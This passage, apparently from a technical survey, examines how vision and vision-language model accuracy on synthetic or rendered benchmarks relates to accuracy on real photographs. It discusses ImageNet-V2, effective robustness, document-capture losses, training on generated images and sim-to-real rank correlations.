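The best-known example involves only photographs. For almost a decade, researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built *ImageNet-V2* by collecting 10,000 new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

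Later models improved slightly more on the new test images than on the old ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. If researchers had tuned their models to the old images, later models should have improved less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidate images, the models' accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

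Recht and colleagues had tried to make ImageNet-v2 as difficult as ImageNet by matching the images' selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that an image shows its class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed why this fell short in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Each image's selection frequency was estimated from only about ten annotators, so it was noisy, and the Flickr pool probably contained more poor images than ImageNet did. A Flickr image with a high estimate would therefore be more likely to have received it by chance than an ImageNet image with the same estimate.

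Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. One pile has coins that always land heads, and the other has fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and, from the fair pile, keeps only the coins that landed heads every time. The two piles now have identical records, but if the person flips the coins again, the fair ones will land heads only half the time.

In their simplified model, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows the intended distribution, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. Here *n* is the number of annotators per image, and α and β describe the spread of quality in the pool. With ten annotators and illustrative values of α = β = 2, 4/14 of the matched set, or 29%, looks like the unfiltered pool. With forty annotators, this share falls to 9%.

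"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" reports new measurements of selection frequency, the share of annotators who judged that an image matched its label, using 40 annotators per image. The average was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas in the original measurements ImageNet-V2's average was two points higher than ImageNet's. Reweighting the ImageNet-V2 images to match ImageNet's selection frequencies, and correcting for the remaining noise, reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from how the images were selected.

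*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) offers another explanation for a substantial part of the drop. More photographs in ImageNet-V2 than in the original ImageNet show several objects with valid labels, and the usual scoring accepts only one. The two explanations may overlap, since annotators might also hesitate over a crowded picture, so we can't add together the shares of the drop attributed to each.

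The same thing can happen in a transfer test. Suppose a designer has three people rate each photograph for clarity and keeps those whose ratings match the rendered scenes. If the photographs in the pool are less clear on average than the scenes, the ones that pass will be less clear than their ratings suggest. The designer can check this by collecting new ratings for the selected photographs.

#### Choosing images that models fail

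Some designers instead look for difficult photographs by keeping those that current models get wrong. This can also select mislabelled photographs, because a model may be marked wrong for a correct answer. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have since relabelled. About 11% of the original labels were wrong overall, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers failed. On ImageNet-V2, 67% of the labels were wrong among the images that the same 66 classifiers all failed.

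Guo fitted a curve that predicts the share of wrong labels from the share of images that pass the filter. For six vision-language models on VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, the curve also predicted how many of the failed questions had a disputed answer, with an average error of 1.6 points. A disputed answer is one that fewer than half of the ten annotators gave, so it may result from an ambiguous question as well as a mistake.

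Human review can remove many of the wrong labels. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out the clear ones with a single object. One annotator checked the labels and judged 10% of them wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet. Even with perfect labels, images chosen because models fail on them can't show how far accuracy would fall on ordinary photographs.

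### Comparing a model with the trend

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, consider two models. One falls from 80% accuracy to 75% on a new test set, and the other from 90% to 76%. The first loses less accuracy, but the second is more accurate on the new set. They judge a model's robustness by comparing its accuracy on the new images with how well models of the same original accuracy usually do on them.

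They call the answer effective robustness:

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁),

where a₁ and a₂ are the model's accuracies on the old and new sets, and β(a₁) is the accuracy expected from a trend line through ordinary models. A positive value means that the model did better than the trend predicts. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues' line is

β(a₁) = 1.11a₁ − 20.2,

in percentage points. It predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier with 78.3% on ImageNet. The model scored 67.0%, so it had a raw drop of 11.3 points but an effective robustness of only 0.3.

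A training method with high effective robustness may still not be useful, because it may lower both accuracies. Taori and colleagues found this with networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a model. On a test of neighbouring video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points above the trend, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

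Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, blur or fog, predicts robustness to new photographs. They found that it barely does. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to these corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help consistently. All the artificial changes were edits to photographs, so the result is indirect evidence about rendered scenes.

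Their analysis assumes that a good classifier should do equally well on the original ImageNet test set and ImageNet-V2, and they cite an experiment in which people did. But Engstrom and colleagues' annotators accepted fewer of the labels in ImageNet-V2 than in the original. Both results could be right if careful people can correctly classify images whose labels quick annotators reject.

#### How far the linear trend holds

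In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for similar trends elsewhere. They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that a move from 98% to 99% covers more distance than one from 50% to 51%. Across 219 models, accuracy on ImageNet explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The linear relationship was almost as strong in a test where 39 models estimated the pose of objects in rendered images. Accuracy under familiar conditions explained 97.5% of the variation in accuracy with new lighting and textures. This test changed the images' appearance within one generator, so it doesn't show that accuracy on rendered images and accuracy on photographs would also be linearly related.

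The trend did not hold for slides of breast tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals in their training data scored from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The hospitals differed in how they stained and scanned the tissue.

More recent work suggests that surface cues often break the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a new test set reveals a model's reliance on such cues, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets they audited still showed the line. The line is therefore poor evidence that models avoid surface cues, because the new images may contain the same cues as the old ones.

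An overall trend can also reverse in parts of a test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of popular test sets on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the new images. Because the researchers used a search method designed to find such subsets, the result shows that reversals can occur but doesn't show how common they are in subsets chosen independently.

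### Measuring drops in vision-language models

Effective robustness is harder to apply to vision-language models. Taori and colleagues fitted their trend line to ordinary classifiers that had all trained on the same ImageNet images. Vision-language models have different and often undisclosed training data, so the result can depend on which models are used to fit the line. Miller and colleagues found a similar effect in wildlife photographs, where models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

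Some older findings have recent parallels. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested a version of CLIP designed for robustness and found that it did even worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' result, but the comparison uses plain accuracies, and the robust version may have been less accurate to begin with. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that larger models were more accurate but often changed their answers under natural perturbations at least as much as smaller ones did.

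Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, give the most direct account of why a vision-language model's drop varies between image sets. They asked models whether an object was present in a photograph. Some questions were misleading because the scene suggested an object that wasn't there, such as a remote control in a living room. In a simplified version of their formula, a model makes errors at rate *e* on ordinary questions and *w* on misleading ones. If a share *d* of the questions mislead, its overall error is

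e + d(w − e).

Suppose model A has an error rate of 5% on ordinary questions and 45% on misleading ones, while model B has rates of 12% and 20%. With no misleading questions, A's error rate is seven points lower than B's. When half the questions are misleading, A's error rate rises to 25% and B's to only 16%. The two models have equal error rates when 7/32 of the questions, or about 22%, are misleading. Compared with a test that has no misleading questions, A's accuracy therefore drops by 4 points on photographs where a tenth of the questions are misleading and by 20 points where half are, although the model is the same.

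Mohammad and Younis estimate w − e, which they call reliance, by editing photographs. They erase an object, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask the model whether the erased object is there. They then take the model's error on this question and subtract its error on a question about an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited picture. General damage from the editing should affect both questions, so the subtraction removes most of it. The excess drop uses people's scores for a similar purpose.

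In a preregistered test, 80% of the questions were misleading. Choosing a model by both its reliance and its ordinary error, rather than by ordinary error alone, reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two collections of photographs. On a third, COCO, it did not help as predicted. A single measure of reliance is unlikely to be enough, because the models that relied too much on the scene were generally not the ones that relied on misleading text in the image.

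## How large the drop has been

Published gaps between synthetic and natural scores range from 78 points in favour of synthetic images to 21 points in favour of photographs. Their average would mean little, because researchers compared different things and used models trained in different ways.

Several studies take one page or question and vary only how the model receives it. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) uses 1,475 generated document pages, each captured again with a camera or a screenshot. *DocPTBench* (2025) compares original documents with photographed ones. For *MathReal* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues started with users' photographs of school mathematics questions and looked for clean copies.

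Other researchers trained models on generated images and then tested them elsewhere. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, trained models to locate objects in pictures. Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *SpaRRTa*, used scenes from Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, and Alam (2026), in *Trace*, used 1,000 kinds of generated visual task. Mushkani (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, did not train any models but compared photographs of streets with AI-generated ones.

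The table lists these results with the comparisons from earlier sections. Scores are out of 100, and a negative drop means models did better on the natural images.

| Study | Models | Training | Match between the sets | Synthetic or clean | Natural | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, 2026 | 58 models, mean | As released | Same pages | 68.8 | 57.2 | 11.6 |
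| *DocPTBench*, 2025 | MinerU2.5, English pages | As released | Same pages | 88.9 | 62.7 | 26.2 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-4-Maverick | Zero-shot | Same questions | – | – | 12.0 |
| Małkiński and colleagues, 2025 | Four models, mean | Zero-shot | Same kind of concept | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Hou and colleagues, 2024 | Nine models, mean | Zero-shot | Similar questions, real diagrams | 58.9 | 60.0 | −1.1 |
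| Tan and colleagues, 2025 | Three models, mean | Zero-shot | Same questions | 55.0 or 74.7, depending on the image generator | 76.3 | −21.3 or −1.7 |
| Mushkani, 2025 | Seven models | Zero-shot | Same questions, different streets | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Just below 0 |
| Dahou and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Zero-shot | Different answer options | 86.7 | 48.2 | 38.5 |
| Rizzoli and colleagues, 2025 | Molmo | Zero-shot | Same question, different scenes | 62 | 37 | 25 |
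| Rizzoli and colleagues, 2025 | Molmo | 1,296 generated images | Same question, different scenes | 96 | 58 | 38 |
| Esfahani and colleagues, 2026 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Rendered scenes | Different task, edited photographs | 77.4 | 38.6 | Not comparable |
| Kargin and colleagues, 2026 | Classifiers on 13 image encoders, mean | Rendered scenes, then photographs | Same relation, different objects | – | 57.6 | Unknown |
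| Alam, 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64,000 generated examples | Unrelated tests | 51.6 | 52.0 | Not comparable |

Scores have dropped most when the task changed along with the images, as in SalBench, and when the model had trained on the synthetic images, which raises the synthetic score most. When only the way a page was captured changed, scores fell by about 12 points on average in the largest study, with wide variation between models. Zero-shot drops have been small when the natural images tested the same kind of concept as the synthetic ones. Models have done better on natural images than on synthetic ones when the synthetic images were poor, or when real content let the models use background knowledge.

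Only document reading has enough data to give even a rough typical drop, and most of that data comes from one benchmark. For someone building a rendered benchmark, the most relevant study would fine-tune a model on rendered scenes and then test it on photographs, with the same question and equal difficulty for people. No study in the table meets all of these conditions.

### The same page as a file and as a photograph

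Real versions of generated documents are unusually easy to make, because anyone can print a file and photograph it. For *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, language models wrote invoices, medical records, contracts and other documents as web pages, and a browser rendered them. Each page's source code provides the correct answer for every version of it. The tested models transcribed the pages, and their score is the average of their scores for text, formulas and tables. To make the real versions, the researchers photographed prints, photocopies and screens. They also took screenshots and applied the kind of compression that social media uses, so some of the real versions are not photographs.

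The average loss was 11.6 points, but results varied widely between models. Dolphin-v2, which specialises in reading documents, lost 21.0 points and Claude Opus 5 lost 7.7, while Gemini-3.1-Pro gained 1.9. General vision-language models lost 9.3 points on average, and the two types of specialist lost 13.0 and 14.2. General models may have seen more photographs in training, but the comparison doesn't test this. Size seems to help up to a point. In the Qwen3.5 family, the loss shrinks from 12.8 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 6.2 at 27 billion, and is about the same at 397 billion. Some of the loss may also come from captures that people would struggle to read. Measuring that would require human transcriptions of both versions.

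The researchers made a third version of each page by adding simulated ageing, uneven lighting, compression and similar damage to the clean file. This lowered the average score by only 3.3 points. A designer who used these effects instead of a camera would have missed more than two-thirds of the loss. Heavier simulated damage might reproduce more of the loss, but the designer would need real captures to know how much to add.

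The losses in *DocPTBench* are larger. MinerU2.5, another specialist, had an average error of 11.1% on original English pages and 37.3% on photographed ones. On Chinese pages its error rose from 17.4% to 47.4%. These figures average the errors in text, formulas, tables and reading order, each measured by how much of the output would need editing. MinerU2.5 was also one of the 58 models in the other study, where it lost 15.8 points. Its losses therefore range from about 16 to 30 points, depending on the documents, the captures and the scoring. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* lists digitally altered pages as well as physical captures in DocPTBench, so simulated effects may account for part of the drop measured there.

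#### Photographed mathematics questions

The photographs that Feng and colleagues collected are often blurred, tilted, shaded or covered in handwriting. For 175 of the questions, they compared each photograph with a clean copy from the web. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy was 12.0 points higher with the clean copies, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in thinking mode was 11.8 points higher. These are rough estimates. If a model got 30% of the questions right with one version of the image and wrong with the other, the standard error would be about 4 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 points.

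The comparison also has biases in both directions. The clean copies were on the web and may have been in the models' training data, which would exaggerate the drop. Some of the photographs contain a surface cue, a student's handwritten answer, which would reduce the drop. Feng and colleagues found that handwritten answers and marks on figures slightly helped two of the strongest models, Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

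The Doubao model did better on photographs without blur than on the clean copies. Feng and colleagues report a difference of 0.21, presumably 21 percentage points, in strict accuracy, which requires every part of an answer to be correct. They suggest that the model had trained on many phone photographs. Handwritten answers could also have contributed. The unblurred photographs are only part of a small set.

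A low score on photographed mathematics is weak evidence that a model can't do the mathematics, because some models' main difficulty was reading the question. On the main test of 480 photographed questions, Grok-4 scored 5.4% from the image alone and 57.7% when it also received the question as typed text. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 51.1% to 61.9% when it wrote out the question and described the figure before answering. The same procedure lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 16.5% to 13.5%, probably because its transcriptions were poor.

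### Different scenes, no training

When the two sets don't share a page, they differ in content as well as style, and either difference can widen or narrow the gap. The four models solved only 18% of the drawn Bongard problems, so their 4-point drop on the photographed ones was a relative drop of about a quarter. With Hou and colleagues' diagrams, the gap depended on whether the questions needed background knowledge.

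Mushkani used 50 photographs of Montreal and 50 images generated by the AI model Stable Diffusion XL. Twelve people from seven community organisations described the scenes using 30 items, ranging from vegetation and seating to overall impression. Seven models then answered the same items zero-shot. Their average agreement with the people across all 30 items ranged from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

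All seven models agreed with people slightly less on the generated pictures than on the photographs, a difference that was small compared with the variation between items. The models ranked in the same order on both sets of images. They did much better on visible features such as vegetation than on qualities such as sustainability.

The gap may come from differences in the scenes rather than the style of the pictures. Some generated scenes showed idealised plazas with plenty of seating, while the photographs included ordinary residential streets. Each set also has only 50 images, with one to three human descriptions per image, so a small gap could come from the choice of scenes or of people. A later paper, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026), again reports higher agreement on photographs for every model, but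 it covers the same 100 images and seven models, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation.

Tan and colleagues found a much larger gap in the same direction with an older image generator. Both results concern AI-generated pictures, though, so they may not apply to rendered scenes.

### Training on generated images can widen the gap and still help

Rizzoli and colleagues divided each image into a three-by-three grid and asked the models which region contained a named object. Their synthetic images show one coloured shape on a black background. They fine-tuned five models on 1,296 of these images, then tested them on new combinations of colour and shape and on 8,548 questions about COCO photographs. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 1,296 COCO examples, balanced by object position and type. Each table cell gives accuracy on the synthetic test, then on COCO.

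| Model | Before training | After training on generated images | After training on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42% / 30% | 100% / 43% | 71% / 67% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67% / 45% | 100% / 65% | 77% / 64% |
| Molmo | 62% / 37% | 96% / 58% | 80% / 45% |
| Qwen2-VL | 61% / 39% | 99% / 60% | 80% / 61% |
| CLIP | 12% / 22% | 100% / 22% | 13% / 36% |

Training on generated images raised Molmo's accuracy on photographs by 21 points. It also widened the gap between its two scores from 25 points to 38, because its synthetic score rose even more:

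change in gap = synthetic gain − natural gain = 34 − 21 = 13 points.

Much of what Molmo learned carried over to photographs, as its score before training shows. Its final scores alone, 96% on coloured shapes and 58% on photographs, might suggest that it had learned a trick that works only on the shapes. CLIP's synthetic score rose from 12% to 100%, but its score on photographs didn't change. A synthetic score near 100% therefore went with gains on photographs of anywhere from 0 to 21 points.

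Part of the remaining gap is because the photographs are harder. After fine-tuning only on photographs, four of the five models still did better on the synthetic test, by 35 points in Molmo's case. COCO images contain about seven objects on average, and a real object can be hard to find or can spread across several regions.

Rizzoli and colleagues tried to make the training images more like photographs by adding other shapes as distractors. With three distractors, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on COCO rose from 42% to 54% and Molmo's from 57% to 60%, but LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 65% to 60% and Qwen2-VL's stayed at 58%. With five distractors, Molmo improved further to 65%, while LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL did worse than with three. Adding distractors is evidently not a reliable way to close the gap.

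#### Compared with training on photographs

With equal numbers of training examples, photographs raised accuracy on COCO by an average of 20 points across the five models, and generated images raised it by 15. The results varied widely between models: LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL did about equally well with either, Molmo gained far more from the generated images, and LLaVA-NeXT and CLIP gained far more from the photographs. The four models other than CLIP achieved most of their improvement on COCO with only 130 generated images.

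Rizzoli and colleagues also emphasise that synthetic training beat training on the full COCO set of 161,086 questions. This comparison is much less informative, because the training on the full set may have gone wrong. The researchers kept the training settings from the small synthetic set, and the trained LLaVA-NeXT produced empty answers and scored 0%, while Molmo often gave answers that were not among the options. The result is poor evidence that models learn less from photographs, especially since training on the small, balanced set of photographs worked well.

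### Transfer without a direct measure of the drop

Kargin and colleagues kept 13 image encoders fixed and trained a probe, or small classifier, on the output of each. In the harder version of their task, the probe had to classify one object as in front of, behind, left of or right of another from the viewpoint of a human figure in the scene. Guessing would score 25%.

To test whether this carried over to real images, they took 1,000 photographs of three Lego objects under varied lighting. Before testing the probes trained on the Unreal scenes, they trained them further on 80% of the photographs. They give no score for probes trained only on rendered scenes, so the experiment measures how much prior training on rendered scenes helps. Probes with that prior training averaged 57.6% across the encoders, against 47.5% for probes trained only on the photographs.

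The benefit varied greatly across encoders. It was 22.0 points for MAE but only 1.8 for VGGT, which had the highest accuracy either way, and the probe for DINO did 1.4 points worse. Because consecutive photographs looked alike, Kargin and colleagues took the test images from the end of each sequence, which left only about 100. The standard error for a single probe is therefore about 5 points, so the small differences could be chance. The average is more convincing because 12 of the 13 encoders benefited, though they all shared the same test photographs.

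VGGT's probes averaged 76.7% on the rendered scenes and 67.0% on the photographs. The difference is not a transfer drop, because the two tests show different objects and the probes for the rendered scenes were trained on about ten times as many images of the kind used in their test.

Alam tested whether much broader training on generated images helps on existing benchmarks. Each task in Trace pairs a program that draws a scene with one that calculates the answer, as in CLEVR, but the scenes range from charts and board games to geometry and 3D objects. Alam trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the calculated ones.

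On new examples of the same tasks, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 16.6 points and the larger one's by 17.3. Their average scores across 24 outside benchmarks rose by 3.5 and 4.1 points, or about one point for every four or five gained on the generated tasks.

That average includes many charts, mathematical diagrams and puzzles, so it doesn't measure transfer to photographs. The gains were smaller on the four perception and counting benchmarks, where most images are photographs. The smaller model gained 1.5 points there and the larger 2.8, compared with 7.4 and 5.6 in visual mathematics. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real scenes, they gained 1.8 and 3.1.

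Reinforcement learning might raise scores regardless of what the images show, such as by teaching a model to reason at greater length. Three other models of the larger size, trained on synthetic data by similar methods, scored only 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than the untrained model, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters. However, they also differed in how much training they had, and Alam trained each size only once.

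Vero, a model trained on 600,000 examples including real images, averaged 52.2% on the outside benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for Alam's larger model after training on 64,000 generated examples. The two training procedures differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which kind of image improves a model more. A fair test would use the same procedure and the same number of examples for both, as Rizzoli and colleagues did in their comparison with the balanced COCO set.

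## Whether a synthetic benchmark ranks models as photographs do

Someone choosing between models may not care how far accuracy drops on photographs, as long as the model with the best synthetic score is also the best on photographs. The size of the drop doesn't show whether the ranking stays the same. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on rendered scenes and 60%, 50% and 40% on photographs. Every score drops by 30 points, but the order is unchanged. If they instead score 70%, 60% and 50% on rendered scenes and 50%, 60% and 70% on photographs, the average drop is zero but the order is reversed.

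### Three measures of agreement

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If model *i* scores xᵢ on the synthetic test and yᵢ on the real one, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. With *n* models and no ties, it simplifies to

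ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Both correlations run from −1 to 1.

Robotics researchers use the mean maximum rank violation to measure how much accuracy someone would lose by trusting the wrong order, which neither correlation shows. For each model, they compare its real score with that of every model the synthetic test wrongly ranks above or below it, and take the largest difference. They then average these differences over all the models, counting zero for any model with no wrongly ordered pairs.

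Say models A, B and C have synthetic scores of 80, 70 and 60 and real scores of 50, 55 and 30. Only A and B are in the wrong order, and their real scores differ by 5 points, so the mean maximum rank violation is

(5 + 5 + 0) / 3 = 3.3 points.

Spearman's correlation is 0.5 and Pearson's is 0.76. If B's real score were 90, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.5, but the mean maximum rank violation would be 26.7 points, because choosing A over B would lower the real score by 40 points.

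*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses all three measures and warns that Pearson's correlation is unstable when models have similar real-world scores. It compares three robot simulators on five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The simulator REALM did best, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.70 and a mean maximum rank violation of 3 points. SIMPLER did worst, with 0.40 and 12.8 points. VLA-Arena averaged 0.575, but its correlation was 0 when the test changed the look of the scene and 1.0 when it changed the wording of the instructions.

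Five models are too few for much confidence in any one of these figures. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 14 give a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more, so a random order would do that well about 12% of the time. The real scores are also uncertain, since each comes from about 45 robot trials and has a standard error of around 7 points.

### How sliding along walls changed the order

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) traced a wrong ranking of models to a specific flaw. It examined Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces that had hosted a public navigation contest in 2019. The task was to use camera images to reach a point at a given distance and direction.

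They trained nine navigation models, which differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. They then set up a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements and made a 3D scan of each. Every model made the same five trips through each arrangement three times, both in the scan and on a real robot. This came to 810 runs, and the half on the robot took about 40 hours.

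Pearson's correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18 with settings close to the contest's. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in the simulator, so their simulated success rates barely differed, while their success on the robot varied widely. The correlation was 0.60 for SPL, a score that also rewards short paths, but ranking the models by simulated SPL still put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

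Much of the problem came from collisions. Simulated agents slid along walls they hit, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Some agents had learned to cut corners by sliding around obstacles. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so some of these agents' paths appeared to go through walls.

This flaw helped some models more than others, so it changed their order as well as raising their scores. One model with a colour camera had an SPL of 0.69 in the simulator and 0.44 on the robot, while one with a depth sensor had 0.64 and 0.59.

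Kadian and colleagues then searched for better simulator settings, trying sliding on and off with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five. The mean maximum rank violation, calculated from their published SPL scores on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from about 11 points to about 4. The new settings still understated SPL by 5 points on average, whereas the original ones had overstated it by 10.

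The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings and measured the result on the same nine models. The best setting had no movement errors, which is suspicious because real robots make them. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the simulator's model of those errors was unrealistic. Turning off sliding is easier to defend, because it would have been a sensible correction whatever its effect on the correlation.

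#### A generic benchmark and a matched one

How a simulation is set up can matter as much as its physics. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, compared five image encoders as components of robot controllers. Scores on CortexBench, a general simulated benchmark, had a correlation of −0.475 with results on four real manipulation tasks. When the researchers simulated those four tasks and matched details such as the number of training demonstrations, the correlation was 0.895.

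Both figures treat each combination of encoder and task as a separate point, so they also reflect how hard the tasks are. Moving the arm to a position succeeded about 90% of the time in both the matched simulation and reality, and pushing a cube scored about 40% in both. This difference between tasks alone produces a high correlation, even if the simulation gives no information about which encoder is better.

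The published scores make it possible to separate the two. Within each task, the correlation across the five encoders is between 0.66 and 0.79, lower than 0.895 but still useful. The encoders' average scores on CortexBench correlate at about −0.03 with their averages on the four real tasks. CortexBench therefore seems to have been uninformative about the encoders' order, rather than reversing it as one might infer from −0.475.

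Few studies compare how models rank on synthetic benchmarks with how they rank on photographs. *Agentic Intelligence for the Physical World* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, lists the link between simulation and reality among five things that current reports rarely state.

### Twenty-two models on renders and photographs

Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for vision-language models in *RealityBench*. They knew of no earlier study that had done so for the same task. Their benchmark uses synthetic versions of the photographs that solar installers and car repairers take to document their work. They also had real photographs for three of the questions, and they tested 22 models on both sets.

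| Question | Real images | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the tape measure read, to within 1/8 inch? | 133 readings from 84 photographs | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Which side of the car is visible? | 117 photographs | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How severe is the damage to the car? | 59 photographs | 0.63 | 0.58 |

All three correlations are well above what chance would produce with 22 models. The renders and photographs are paired with the same question but show different scenes. In the renders, for example, the tape measures the gap between a solar panel and a roof, while the photographs show tapes held against monitors, tables and a fence.

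Reading the tape was the hardest of the three. The table gives the share of readings that eight of the models got right.

| Model | Renders | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4% | 27% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1% | 13% |

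Eighteen of the 22 models did better on the photographs, and the average rose from 12% to 18%. The benchmark therefore understated most scores but still ranked the models roughly correctly. GLM-5.3 Flash is the largest exception, but its score on the photographs is unreliable because Perrault and colleagues left out the 54 of its 133 answers that hit the length limit, and the remaining readings may have been easier.

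The correlation for damage severity may be too low because the test used only 59 real photographs. Each score therefore has a standard error of about 6.5 points, while the standard deviation across the 22 scores is only about 9. Every model saw the same photographs, so some of that error is shared, but the rest changes the models' ranking. One researcher supplied all the severity ratings, so that person's errors of judgement could also affect the ranking.

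### General ability as another explanation

Two tests can rank models alike without measuring the same skill, because some models are better at almost everything. If each test has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and the tests have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

*SYNCR* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is a synthetic benchmark of 4,000 questions that require a model to combine information from several videos. The researchers tested 17 open-weight models on it and on two parts of MVU-Eval, a benchmark of real videos. Scores on SYNCR had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with scores on MVU-Eval's questions about time and 0.92 with scores on its questions that compare videos. Both correlations are higher than any of RealityBench's, although MVU-Eval asks different questions from SYNCR.

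To allow for general ability, Ghazanfari and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of the agreement that a third variable can account for. If *z* is that variable, the partial correlation is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Using the logarithm of model size as *z* lowered the correlations to 0.78 and 0.87. But size is a poor measure of general ability. LLaVA-OneVision with 72 billion parameters averaged 25.2% on SYNCR, barely above the 24.4% expected from guessing, while Qwen3-VL with 4 billion averaged 32.9%. The adjustment therefore leaves much of the difference in general ability. Ghazanfari and colleagues warn that a general ability to understand video could produce the correlations, and that the result does not show that SYNCR isolates reasoning across videos.

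A better check is whether a synthetic score predicts the matching real score more closely than it predicts unrelated ones. In RealityBench's published results for the 22 models, scores for reading rendered tapes have a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with scores for reading real tapes, 0.60 with scores for naming the side of a real car, and −0.22 with scores for judging real damage. Scores for judging rendered damage have a correlation of −0.30 with scores for reading real tapes.

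If general ability explained everything, all of these correlations would be positive. It could explain some of the agreement on tapes and car sides, but not why models that read tapes well tend to judge damage slightly worse. At least part of what carries over to photographs is therefore specific to the question. That part may sometimes be a tendency to give certain answers rather than a visual skill, since a model that tends to call any damage "severe" would probably do so on both kinds of image.

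### Close competitors

A correlation also depends on how much the tested models differ. Suppose their true abilities have a standard deviation of σ, and each test adds its own independent error with a standard deviation of τ. The expected correlation between the two tests is

σ² / (σ² + τ²).

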